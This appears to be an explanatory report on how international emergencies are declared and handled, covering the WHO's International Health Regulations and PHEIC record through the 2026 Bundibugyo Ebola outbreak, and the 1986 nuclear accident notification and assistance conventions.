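The Regulations define a temporary recommendation as "non-binding advice". Ashley Dalton, a British health minister, emphasised this in *International Health Regulations amendments* (2025), a statement to both Houses of the UK Parliament. She added that nobody in the negotiations had proposed letting the WHO impose lockdowns, mandatory vaccination or border restrictions on the United Kingdom.

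States have binding duties, but most apply before any declaration. They must notify the WHO of events, answer requests for verification, keep supplying information and maintain the ability to detect and respond to outbreaks. Declaring a PHEIC mainly changes what the WHO does. It can then share the affected state's information more widely. It must also coordinate international activities for states that want its help, and work to remove barriers to fair access to medicines, vaccines and tests. States undertake to help each other on request, though only "subject to applicable law and available resources". Any further legal effect comes from national laws that governments have linked to a PHEIC.

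States may also impose stricter measures than the WHO recommends. For example, the port city's neighbour might close its border to everyone from the city, although the Director-General recommended only screening. Article 43 permits this if the closure is based on scientific principles and evidence and is no more restrictive than reasonably available alternatives. When the evidence is insufficient, as it nearly always is at the start of an outbreak, the state may rely on whatever information is available, which gives the neighbour considerable discretion.

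If a neighbouring country closes its border, it must report the closure to the WHO within 48 hours and give its health reasons, because the closure refuses people entry. It must also review the measure within three months. The WHO can ask the neighbour to reconsider, and the affected country can request consultations, which the Director-General may facilitate under the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations. If the neighbour keeps the border closed, the Regulations provide no penalty, and the dispute goes to arbitration only if both countries have accepted it. A new committee of all the parties is meant to help states apply the Regulations, but its mandate is expressly "non-punitive".

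This weakness also affects notification. A government that reports within three days, as it should, may lose trade and travel with much of the world in the second week. Having seen this, the next government with an unexplained cluster of pneumonia may hesitate to report it.

### The new tier above a PHEIC

Until 2025, a PHEIC was the highest level of alert in the Regulations. The WHO nevertheless declared COVID-19 a pandemic, a step outside the PHEIC terminology, as *A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states' inclusion of public health* (2024) noted. The 2024 amendments created a formal higher tier, the "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC that arises from a communicable disease and meets all of the following conditions:

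- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of those states' health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The Director-General first determines whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) and, if so, whether it is also a pandemic emergency. The definition of a pandemic emergency includes events at "high risk" of exceeding health systems' capacity, so the Director-General can declare one before hospitals are full. A chemical release could qualify as a PHEIC but not as a pandemic emergency, which must involve a communicable disease.

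The higher tier adds little legal force. The same articles on recommendations, assistance and access to health products apply to both tiers, and the recommendations are equally non-binding. Declaring the higher tier mainly signals greater urgency. That could help in a severe pandemic, but governments might also start to treat an ordinary PHEIC as less serious and wait for the higher tier before acting.

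Devex reported that a draft under negotiation also included a lower tier, an "early action alert" for events that fell short of a PHEIC. A review committee had earlier warned that an intermediate level would not fix states' failure to act on WHO advice. States dropped the proposal. The Director-General can still share information and offer help before a PHEIC, but cannot formally declare a lower level of emergency.

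### Which states rejected the amendments

Amendments to the Regulations bind every party that does not opt out in time, as the South Centre (2025), a policy organisation of developing countries, explained. A treaty usually binds only the states that ratify it. WHO (2024) notified states of the changes on 19 September 2024, and most had until 19 July 2025 to object. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. The new text applied to 182 of 196 states, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*.

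Eleven of the other fourteen had rejected the amendments. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines needed their parliaments' approval first and were expected to withdraw their rejections once they had it. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States objected on political grounds, mostly over sovereignty. The remaining three, Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, had earlier refused a change that shortened the waiting period, so the amendments were not due to take effect for them until September 2026.

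States' public positions were a poor guide to what they did later. When the Assembly adopted the amendments, Russia stressed its right to reject them, according to the Third World Network, but it let the deadline pass without rejecting them. The Council of the European Union (2025) invited EU members to accept the text without reservations where it touched on common EU rules, but five members rejected it, four of them for procedural reasons.

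*The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024) recorded that the United States had proposed revisions together with forty other states and endorsed the outcome in 2024. On 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it had formally rejected the amendments, Aboulenein (2025) reported for Reuters. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said this protected American sovereignty, but the Reuters report noted that nothing in the amendments overrides it. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said the decision rested on "inaccuracies" and that American negotiators had helped write the text, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO head: US rejection of international rules on health threats is based on inaccuracies*. The wording supports him, since the recommendations remain advice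 at both levels of alert.

A state that rejects the amendments is still bound by the earlier version of the Regulations, which already required notification within 24 hours and contained the PHEIC procedure. In January 2025, Trump also began a twelve-month withdrawal from the WHO, which set the American departure for January 2026. The Regulations have no express rule for a party that leaves the organisation, but a party need not be a WHO member, as Liechtenstein and the Holy See are not. On that reading, the United States remains bound after it leaves and must still report a dangerous outbreak to the WHO within 24 hours.

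## The record of WHO declarations

As of 4 December 2026, the WHO had declared nine public health emergencies of international concern since the current International Health Regulations took effect in 2007. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared the latest, over an Ebola epidemic, on 17 May 2026. The time from first notice to declaration has ranged from 12 days to almost a year.

| Emergency | First notice to the WHO | First committee meeting | Declaration | Days from notice to meeting | Days from notice to declaration | End |
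|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 13 | 13 | 10 August 2010 |
| Polio | – | 28 April 2014 | 5 May 2014 | – | – | Continuing |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 136 | 138 | 29 March 2016 |
| Zika and microcephaly | 30 October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 1 February 2016 | 94 | 94 | 18 November 2016 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 October 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 77 | 350 | 26 June 2020 |
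| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 22 | 30 | 5 May 2023 |
| Mpox (first) | 7 May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 47 | 77 | 11 May 2023 |
| Mpox (second) | – | 14 August 2024 | 14 August 2024 | – | – | 5 September 2025 |
| Bundibugyo Ebola | 5 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 14 | 12 | Continuing |

The table's dates of first notice are less exact than they look. In April 2009 Mexico reported a cluster of respiratory illness before anyone knew a new virus was the cause. In March 2015 Brazil told the WHO about an illness with a rash, but the table uses the date of Brazil's October report of babies born with microcephaly, an abnormally small head. The polio and second mpox emergencies have no single starting date because both diseases had already circulated for years.

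The table also leaves out events that the WHO considered but did not declare emergencies. The Emergency Committee on MERS, a respiratory disease first found in Saudi Arabia, met ten times between 2013 and 2015 without advising a declaration.

### The charge of exaggeration in 2009

The first Emergency Committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared a PHEIC the day the committee met, and the committee asked countries to look harder for unusual outbreaks of flu-like illness, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*. On 11 June 2009, Chan also raised the WHO's separate influenza scale to its highest phase, which indicates a pandemic.

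The pandemic was milder than many had feared. Governments had bought large stocks of vaccine, partly under contracts tied to the WHO's pandemic phase, and critics began to ask who had profited. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, accused the WHO and national authorities of exaggerating the danger and wasting public money. The same month, Cohen and Carter reported in the *BMJ* that experts who helped to write the WHO's pandemic guidance had taken payments from makers of flu drugs. The WHO had not disclosed these payments. It was also keeping the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret, so outsiders could not check whether they had similar ties.

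A review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in May 2011 that it had found no evidence of malfeasance and no direct evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. But it criticised the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency committee members secret, handling conflicts of interest badly and making the pandemic phases needlessly complicated. The WHO now publishes members' names.

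The review was not fully independent, because the Director-General had appointed its members, but it criticized the WHO, which makes a whitewash less likely. The mild outcome does not show that the declaration was wrong, because a PHEIC is a finding about risk, and in April 2009 nobody knew how deadly the virus would be.

### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

Guinea reported Ebola to the WHO on 23 March 2014. The disease soon reached Liberia and Sierra Leone, and on 21 June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) called the epidemic out of control. Chan first convened an Emergency Committee on 6 August and declared a PHEIC two days later. By then the affected countries had reported about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths.

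An Associated Press investigation published in March 2015, based on internal WHO emails and documents, found that senior officials had discussed a declaration in early June 2014, two months before it came. A memo to Chan warned that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee, might look like a "hostile act". The officials worried about angering African governments, damaging their economies and disrupting the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. Under the Regulations, the Director-General must consider interference with travel and trade, but a government's anger is not among the criteria. The officials' correspondence is some of the clearest evidence of politicization in the record. Some of their reluctance was not political, though it was perhaps mistaken, since they saw a declaration as a last resort that would add little to the response.

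An assessment panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, concluded in July 2015 that the delay in declaring Ebola an emergency was unjustifiable. According to Medical Brief, David Durrheim, Laurence Gostin and Keymanthri Moodley later wrote in *The Lancet* that the process for declaring a PHEIC often appears "more political than technical", and cited reports condemning a four-month delay after Ebola had crossed borders.

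The epidemic eventually infected more than 28,600 people and killed over 11,000. No one can say how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved. Much of the help arrived several weeks after the declaration, with the largest foreign deployments coming only in September, around the time the UN Security Council took up the epidemic.

*Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses* (Hoffman and Silverberg, 2018) compared the H1N1, West African Ebola and Zika emergencies. It divided each delay into the time before health systems detected the outbreak and the time before the world mobilised, and found that slow mobilisation accounted for more of the delay than poor surveillance. It also checked seven hypotheses against the three cases. Responses were quicker when the disease was new, when the outbreak did not coincide with holidays and when Americans had caught it, but not when the disease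 was more severe or threatened more people.

Three cases cannot establish any of these causes, and the researchers presented their hypotheses as a starting point for further testing. The 2026 Ebola epidemic provides a small test. An American surgeon in Congo caught the disease, but a laboratory confirmed his infection on 20 May, three days after the declaration.

### COVID-19, January 2020

On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China picked up a public notice from health authorities in Wuhan about cases of pneumonia. Tedros convened a committee of 15 members on 22 January. They were almost evenly split on whether the outbreak met the criteria, and continued the meeting the next day. The committee asked the Chinese authorities for more data (Villarreal, 2022). Several members thought it was too early to decide, since China had reported nearly all of the 557 confirmed cases. Some also objected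 to having only two choices, emergency or no emergency.

Tedros did not declare a PHEIC. When the committee met again on 30 January, China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 18 other countries had a total of 83. This time nearly all the members favoured a declaration, and Tedros made it that day. Jee (2020), in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*, gives a member's view that the declaration was partly meant to alert countries with weak public health systems so that they could prepare.

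The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reviewed these events at the World Health Assembly's request. Its chairs were Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. In May 2021 the panel concluded that the WHO could have declared a PHEIC on 22 January. But it found a longer delay afterwards, as too many governments spent February waiting to see what would happen and took strong measures only when their hospitals began to fill.

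On 11 March Tedros described COVID-19 as a pandemic, a word that then had no legal effect under the Regulations. By then there were more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries. The committee's hesitation had delayed the emergency declaration by eight days, but 41 days passed between that declaration and the pandemic announcement, after which many governments finally acted. The panel criticised the Regulations for slowing action and wanted the WHO to have the power to publish outbreak information without a government's prior approval.

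Critics have also accused the WHO of being too lenient with China. The experts' split in January 2020 could reflect such leniency, but it could equally reflect too little data and a definition that allowed either answer. Emails revealed officials' motives in the West Africa case, but nothing comparable has come out about the January deliberations.

### Mpox, 2022 and 2024

Britain reported a case of mpox to the WHO on 7 May 2022, and dozens of countries where the disease had not usually spread soon found cases too. The Emergency Committee advised against a declaration in June. When it met again on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it, Tedros told reporters. He declared a PHEIC anyway on 23 July, when 75 countries and territories had reported more than 16,000 cases and five deaths.

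When Tedros declared mpox an emergency, he became the first Director-General to do so against the majority view of the emergency committee. Members who opposed a declaration pointed out that the disease was killing few people and was spreading mainly among men who have sex with men, who might suffer stigma. Those in favour answered that mpox was spreading in a new way and that the chance to stop it from becoming permanently established might soon pass. Tedros gave his own assessment of each factor in the Regulations alongside the committee's views, so readers could see where he differed from the majority.

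His decision was lawful, since the committee only advises. It is hard to judge from the result whether he was right. Cases fell and the emergency ended within ten months, but vaccination and changes in behaviour might have reduced cases without the declaration.

The mpox outbreak of 2024 raised the question of whether the WHO had waited too long. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared a continental emergency on 13 August, and the WHO declared a PHEIC a day later. This sequence does not show that the first declaration caused the second, because Tedros had announced a week earlier that he would convene a committee. *Dealing with mpox in southeast Asia*, a journal editorial, noted that the WHO had made no declaration in July, when Uganda, Rwanda, Kenya and Burundi first reported cases, and mentioned suggestions that such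 decisions are political. Africa CDC's declaration does show that a regional body can declare an emergency of its own. *From PHEIC to PHECs* treats this power as a pivotal development for Africa, and records criticism of how the WHO's committees choose members and apply the criteria.

### Bundibugyo Ebola, 2026

The WHO received an alert on 5 May 2026 about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the Congolese province of Ituri, where four health workers had died within four days. According to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), a laboratory in Kinshasa identified the Bundibugyo virus, a relatively rare species of Ebola virus, on 15 May. Uganda confirmed an imported case the same day.

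Tedros declared a PHEIC two days later. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the evidence he had at the time. Congo had only eight confirmed cases, but it also had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than anyone had found. Two people with no apparent link to each other had carried the virus to Kampala, and there was no approved vaccine or treatment. (A later WHO bulletin dates the decision to 16 May, but the formal statement is dated 17 May, and Tedros said that he made it early on Sunday, which was the 17th.)

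The Emergency Committee had not yet met. In a briefing on 20 May, Tedros said this was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening a committee (WHO, 2026). This is consistent with the table, where the committee met before the declaration or on the same day in the other eight cases. Tedros based the decision on Article 12 of the Regulations, his consultation with the two health ministers and the need for urgent action.

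The declaration cites paragraph 2 of Article 12. Under that paragraph, if the Director-General and the affected state agree there is an emergency, the committee needs to advise only on recommendations. The rule existed before 2026, but no Director-General had used it in this way.

Paragraph 4 of the same article supports the opposing argument, because it lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider, and on 17 May there was no advice to consider. The statement of that day does not include the committee's advice in its list of the information and risks he had weighed. It records that he consulted the two governments and includes thanks to both for their frankness about the risk, but it does not explicitly state that they agreed. The question had little practical effect, since the committee met on 19 May and supported his finding.

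Tedros still had to consult the committee before he could issue temporary recommendations. The declaration therefore contained only "WHO advice", and the formal recommendations followed on 22 May in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Neither text is binding, so states lost little by receiving the advice first.

This was the fastest declaration in the table. The time from first notice to declaration was 338 days shorter than for the previous large Ebola epidemic in the same part of Congo. The declaration did not bring the epidemic under control. In August the committee expressed grave concern about the epidemic's growth, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in Congo by 17 November. Tedros extended the PHEIC the next day.

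Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* describes attacks on health workers, supplies that did not reach several centres of the outbreak, and medical staff reportedly unpaid since August. Infections and deaths were rising about twice as fast as in the first six months of the West African outbreak. By the time Tedros briefed the press in May, he had released US$3.9 million from the WHO's emergency fund. In late November, WHO (2026) updated its recommendations and called for better security and faster research.

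Uganda had the same declaration but a very different outcome. It traced the contacts of its first patients, postponed a religious festival that can attract two million people, and found no new cases after 16 July. The comparison is imperfect because Uganda began with two imported cases and had no war in the affected area. Still, it suggests that a government's ability to contain an outbreak matters more than whether a declaration comes a few weeks earlier or later. A late declaration might have made things worse in both countries.

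### Have the committees been consistent?

*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 66 committee statements about nine events and checked which parts of the PHEIC definition the committee had relied on in each. The committees often failed to explain which parts an event had met, and interpreted the same words differently from one event to another.

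The Ebola epidemic of 2018 to 2020 in eastern Congo is the clearest example. In April 2019 the committee saw no added benefit in declaring a PHEIC. It met again on 14 June, after cases had appeared in Uganda. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019) records that the members considered the outbreak extraordinary and accepted that the disease had spread internationally, but advised against a declaration because they thought formal recommendations would not improve the response.

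Under the Regulations, the test is whether an event may *require* a coordinated international response. The committee instead considered whether a declaration would *help* the response already under way. An epidemic can meet the first test and fail the second, for example if aid agencies are already at work and a declaration would mainly frighten airlines. The committee's concern was reasonable, but once members weigh the effects of declaring, outsiders can no longer predict the committee's advice from the facts of an outbreak. The committee changed its advice on 17 July, three days after a case was confirmed in Goma, a city with an international airport.

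The study by Mullen and colleagues is limited by its reliance on published statements, which are summaries. A committee may have applied the criteria carefully in private but explained its decision badly in public. The later study by Hemmat and colleagues pointed to the same problem, which seems to have continued after the pandemic.

### Do states follow the advice on travel?

The WHO usually advises against closing borders during a PHEIC. It argues that closures push travellers onto unmonitored routes and delay aid workers and supplies. Many governments have closed their borders despite this advice.

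Rhymer and Speare (2017), in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, compared national travel policies during the West African Ebola epidemic with the WHO's recommendations. They found policies for 187 countries, of which 58 (31 per cent) went beyond or disregarded the recommendations. Forty-three of the 58 barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola. The other 69 per cent cannot all be counted as obeying the WHO, because some had few travellers from the region and probably no reason to impose a ban.

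Lee, Grépin and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of WHO's Temporary Recommendations on international travel and trade measures*, examined the WHO's advice during PHEICs, including its initial recommendation against any travel or trade restriction for COVID-19. Virtually every country went on to restrict travel in some form. Island states such as New Zealand used strict border controls to keep the virus out for long periods, so low compliance may partly reflect advice that did not suit every country.

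In 2026 the first entry ban took effect on 18 May, a day after the WHO's Ebola declaration. The United States barred certain foreigners who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, according to CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States* (2026). South Sudan had no confirmed case at the time. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) reported that the WHO's decision had prompted governments to tighten their rules, and Tourism Update's *Countries tighten travel rules amid Ebola outbreak* listed entry bans and quarantine requirements in North America and Africa. Uganda, which had Ebola cases of its own, closed its border with Congo.

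The EU followed the WHO's advice. Its Health Security Committee decided on 22 May that passengers from the affected countries did not need entry screening. In June the United States urged European governments to impose restrictions before the football World Cup, but the European Commission saw no evidence that they were necessary, according to Polity's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026). The two sides kept their opposing positions even though both had the same declaration and recommendations.

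### Does fear of trade losses keep governments silent?

At the end of May 2026, Tedros asked governments to reconsider their restrictions and warned that travel bans could discourage countries from reporting openly (Anadolu Agency, *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*, 2026).

There is good evidence that reporting an outbreak can be costly. Cash and Narasimhan (2000), in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, described what happened after Peru reported cholera in 1991 and India reported plague in 1994. Trading partners restricted imports or travel well beyond what the health risk justified, at an estimated cost of hundreds of millions of dollars to Peru and well over a billion to India. In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus. Within days, dozens of countries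 had stopped flights or barred travellers from the region, and South Africa's government complained that it was being punished for good science.

The evidence that such losses lead governments to conceal outbreaks is weaker. David Heymann, a former senior WHO official, said in a talk summarised in *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* that some countries had failed to report infections under the Regulations of 1969, in some cases to avoid economic sanctions. This is an insider's account rather than a measurement. Concealed outbreaks are also hard to count, and the length of a delay does not show whether a government hid an outbreak or health workers missed it. In Ituri in 2026, about 19 days passed between the first known patient's symptoms and laboratory confirmation. WHO (2026) attributed the gap to health workers not suspecting Ebola, partly because other illnesses with similar symptoms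 were circulating.

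## The 1986 nuclear accident conventions

Soviet officials knew within a day that an explosion had destroyed a nuclear reactor at Chernobyl, but they told no other country. Two treaties followed. One obliges states to report nuclear accidents that may affect other countries, and the other sets out how a state can ask for help, but neither gives anyone the power to declare an emergency.

### The silence after Chernobyl

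The Chernobyl reactor exploded at 1.23 am on Saturday 26 April 1986, during a test. Winds carried radioactive material north-west across the Baltic. On Monday morning, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Staff first looked for a leak at their own plant, but other Swedish stations also measured raised levels, and wind records pointed to the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked whether there had been an accident, and Soviet officials denied it. At 9 pm Moscow time that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, a newsreader on Soviet television read out a statement of a few sentences.

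Those hours mattered because iodine tablets protect the thyroid best when taken before or soon after exposure. Poland had to rely on its own measurements and began distributing iodine on 29 April, eventually giving it to about 18 million people. It could have started earlier if it had been warned on Saturday, 26 April.

### Why agreement took only five months

The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international warning system in a televised speech on 14 May. That summer, government experts drafted both treaties in Vienna in under four weeks. They worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material. The IAEA's members adopted the treaties on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The notification treaty took effect a month later, according to NEA's *Convention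 on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, and the assistance treaty on 26 February 1987, according to NEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. (The NEA is the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD.)

Cameron (1988), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, attributed the consensus to a sense of common interest among governments with nuclear plants and those that an accident might affect. A country with reactors could be the source of the next radioactive cloud or lie in its path. The drafters could also draw on a 1963 Nordic agreement on mutual help in radiation accidents and on guidelines for emergency assistance that the IAEA had published in 1984. The notification treaty needed the consent of only three states to take effect.

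Perhaps the main reason was that the treaties required little of states. They set no safety standards for reactors, gave the IAEA no right to investigate accidents, and provided no compensation to foreign farmers for contaminated crops. States did not adopt binding safety rules for nuclear power plants until 1994, in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers only civil plants on land. A law journal note, *Chernobyl*, recommended amending the notification treaty to cover all nuclear incidents as well as accidents, so that states would also have to report smaller failures.

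### When a state must notify

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, whose text the Centre for International Law has published, requires a state to notify when all of these conditions hold:

- An accident involves a listed facility or activity that belongs to the state, or to people or companies under its "jurisdiction or control".
- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape.
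- The material has crossed a border or may cross one.
- The release could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state.

The list of facilities covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", plants that make or reprocess fuel, waste facilities, and the transport and storage of fuel and waste. It also covers radioactive materials used in medicine, farming, industry and research, or to power spacecraft. A Soviet satellite carrying a reactor had crashed in northern Canada in 1978.

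The list covers reactors on warships, since the words "any nuclear reactor" contain no military exception, but it does not include nuclear weapons. Article 3 allows states to report other nuclear accidents voluntarily, without naming weapons, and in 1986 the five recognised nuclear-weapon states declared that they would report weapons accidents too. In a 2006 report with the IAEA, the NEA interpreted these commitments as implicitly covering military nuclear facilities.

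The state must notify the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith", giving the nature, time and location of the accident. The treaty sets no deadline in hours. The state must then promptly send whatever it knows about the cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather, radiation measurements, protective measures and the likely course of the release. It must update this information as the situation develops and, as far as reasonably practicable, answer questions from affected countries. The IAEA forwards the first notification to all parties and its own members. Every party must have a contact point available at all hours.

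The weakest part of the treaty is its condition about "radiological safety significance", a phrase it does not define. In 1986 even authorities within one country disagreed on how much radiation was safe. The West German federal government recommended a limit of 500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of radioactive iodine per litre of milk, while the state of Hesse set its limit at 20. If milk across a border reached 100 becquerels per litre, officials could disagree about whether the release was significant enough to require notification.

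A fixed number would have made breaches easier to prove, but it might also have given a government an excuse to wait for measurements. Under the words "could be", a government must warn others before anyone knows how far the material will travel. However, the government with the most to lose makes this judgement first. If another state disagrees, the two must negotiate, and only after a year can either take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. States can opt out of that step, as Algeria did and Uzbekistan did in 2025, according to Verdragenbank's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a Dutch government treaty record.

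### Asking for help

Any party to the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* may ask the others, or the IAEA, for help, even if the accident happened elsewhere. The requesting state must describe what it needs as far as it can. Each state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse.

The state that requests help directs the operation on its own territory. A foreign team has its own leader, who supervises its staff and equipment and works with the local authorities. This control makes it easier for a government to accept help from a rival, but it also leaves an incompetent or secretive government in charge.

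A state can give help free or charge for it, and when considering whether to give it free, it must consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. The state receiving help must exempt foreign staff from taxes on their work and give them immunity from arrest and prosecution for what they do as part of their duties. It must also handle third-party claims for damage the team causes, except where an individual is guilty of wilful misconduct. Without such terms, a foreign engineer might hesitate to move a leaking radioactive source through a city. But a state can opt out of the main immunity and liability rules when it joins, so a team still has to check what protection it will have.

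Both sides must keep confidential information secret and use it only for the operation. The assisting state must also try to coordinate with the host before telling the public about its help.

### The IAEA's emergency centre and the INES scale

The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna receives notifications and requests around the clock. It took this name and a wider role in 2005. The centre also handles events that the treaties do not strictly cover, including deliberate attacks. It posts information on a secure website for governments. A separate committee coordinates the IAEA's work with bodies such as the WHO, Interpol and the World Meteorological Organization.

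A response network, created in 2000 and now called RANET, lists the experts and equipment that states are prepared to send. The IAEA also runs exercises. In one, held on 11 and 12 May 2005, participants exchanged messages about an imaginary accident at Romania's Cernavoda power plant and looked for failures in communication.

The IAEA and the NEA introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to inform the public how serious an event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl is rated level 7. The country where the event happened assigns the rating. No legal duty depends on the rating, so even level 7 does not oblige any state to evacuate people, send help or restrict food.

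The IAEA can relay a warning, offer help and publish its own assessment, but its Director General has no equivalent of the WHO's power to declare a PHEIC. The state where an accident happened first decides whether it must report the accident, how severe the event is and whether it wants help. Other states then decide how to respond.

### Goiânia, 1987

On 13 September 1987, two scrap collectors in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a radioactive source from a radiotherapy machine in an abandoned clinic. A scrap dealer noticed that the material inside glowed blue and shared it with family and friends. A physicist recognised the danger on 29 September, after 16 days. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated.

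The notification treaty covers material for medical use, but Brazil had no duty to notify because the contamination stayed within its borders. The assistance treaty applies whether or not contamination crosses a border. Brazil had signed it but not yet ratified it, and sought help under its terms through the IAEA. Foreign specialists in radiation injuries joined the Brazilian doctors. The treaty worked well here, but Brazil wanted the help and nobody else stood to gain from keeping the accident secret.

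### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and cut the power that cooled the reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. It became the worst emergency at a nuclear power plant since Chernobyl, according to GreenFacts' *Consequences of the Fukushima nuclear accident*. Japan informed the IAEA on the first day. Its severity rating lagged behind events:

| Date in 2011 | Days after the accident | Japan's INES rating |
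|---|---|---|
| 12 March | 1 | 4 |
| 18 March | 7 | 5 |
| 12 April | 32 | 7 |

By 15 March the French nuclear safety authority was already describing the accident as level 6. The final rating reflected releases that had mostly happened weeks earlier. The late rating did not delay the main evacuation, since Japan had ordered people out of a 20-kilometre zone by the evening of 12 March. But foreign governments had to decide what to tell their citizens without a rating they could trust. The United States advised Americans to stay at least 80 kilometres away.

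Critics said the IAEA did little more than repeat information from Japan. In September 2011 its members asked it to publish its own analysis of an emergency and how the emergency might develop. This improved the advice available to other countries but left the decision with the affected state.

### The ruthenium cloud, 2017

In early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that forms in nuclear fuel. They found almost no other radioactive substances, so an explosion at a working reactor was an unlikely source. No government had reported an accident. The IAEA asked its members for measurements and for information about any event that might explain them, but no country admitted to one.

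France's radiation protection institute traced the cloud to an area between the Volga and the Ural Mountains. Russia's weather service had found raised levels near Mayak, a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, but the plant's operator denied any accident. In 2019 Olivier Masson and colleagues combined more than 1,300 measurements from across Europe and beyond, and concluded that the source was a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, probably Mayak.

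People within a few kilometres of the source might have needed protection, but the French institute judged the levels in Europe harmless. Even if Russia had admitted the release, it could therefore have argued that the material had no safety significance abroad. The measurements narrowed down the source, but no outside body could inspect the plant or decide whether Russia had broken the treaty.

### Zaporizhzhia since 2022

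At 6.41 am Vienna time on 24 February 2022, the IAEA's emergency manager learned that Russian troops had reached the Chernobyl site. Ukraine's nuclear regulator had reported this through the contact point it maintains under the notification treaty, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022). No radioactive material had escaped, so the treaty did not strictly require the report. The IAEA put extra staff on standby the same day.

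On 4 March Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, after shelling started a fire there. The IAEA's centre moved to its highest level of response, although again no radioactive material had been released. Fedchenko, Maksymenko and Sinovets, in *Attacks on nuclear installations in Ukraine*, called the assault the first direct military attack on a large working nuclear power plant.

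Ukraine asked the IAEA for help on 1 March 2022. On 22 April it sent the agency and 31 of its members a detailed list of the equipment it needed, NEI Magazine reported. Some radiation monitors and protective clothing arrived within days. Getting experts into the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant took six months, because the IAEA first had to negotiate with both Ukraine and Russia. Inspectors have been stationed there since September 2022, but by the end of that year the IAEA had not got agreement on a protection zone around the plant. In autumn 2025 the plant went without outside power for about a month, and the IAEA arranged local ceasefires so that crews could repair the lines.

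Occupation also makes it unclear who would have to report an accident. Novotná and Handrlica, in *Playing with Fire at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* (2024), argue that Russia would, because it controls the plant and could best find out what had happened. The plant remains under Ukrainian jurisdiction, but Ukraine cannot report an accident it has no way to observe. They also argue that Ukraine could still request assistance, since the accident would affect its territory. These readings make practical sense, but the treaty's phrase "jurisdiction or control" gives neither priority. A country that blamed its enemy for an accident would also have a reason to shape its account of the cause.

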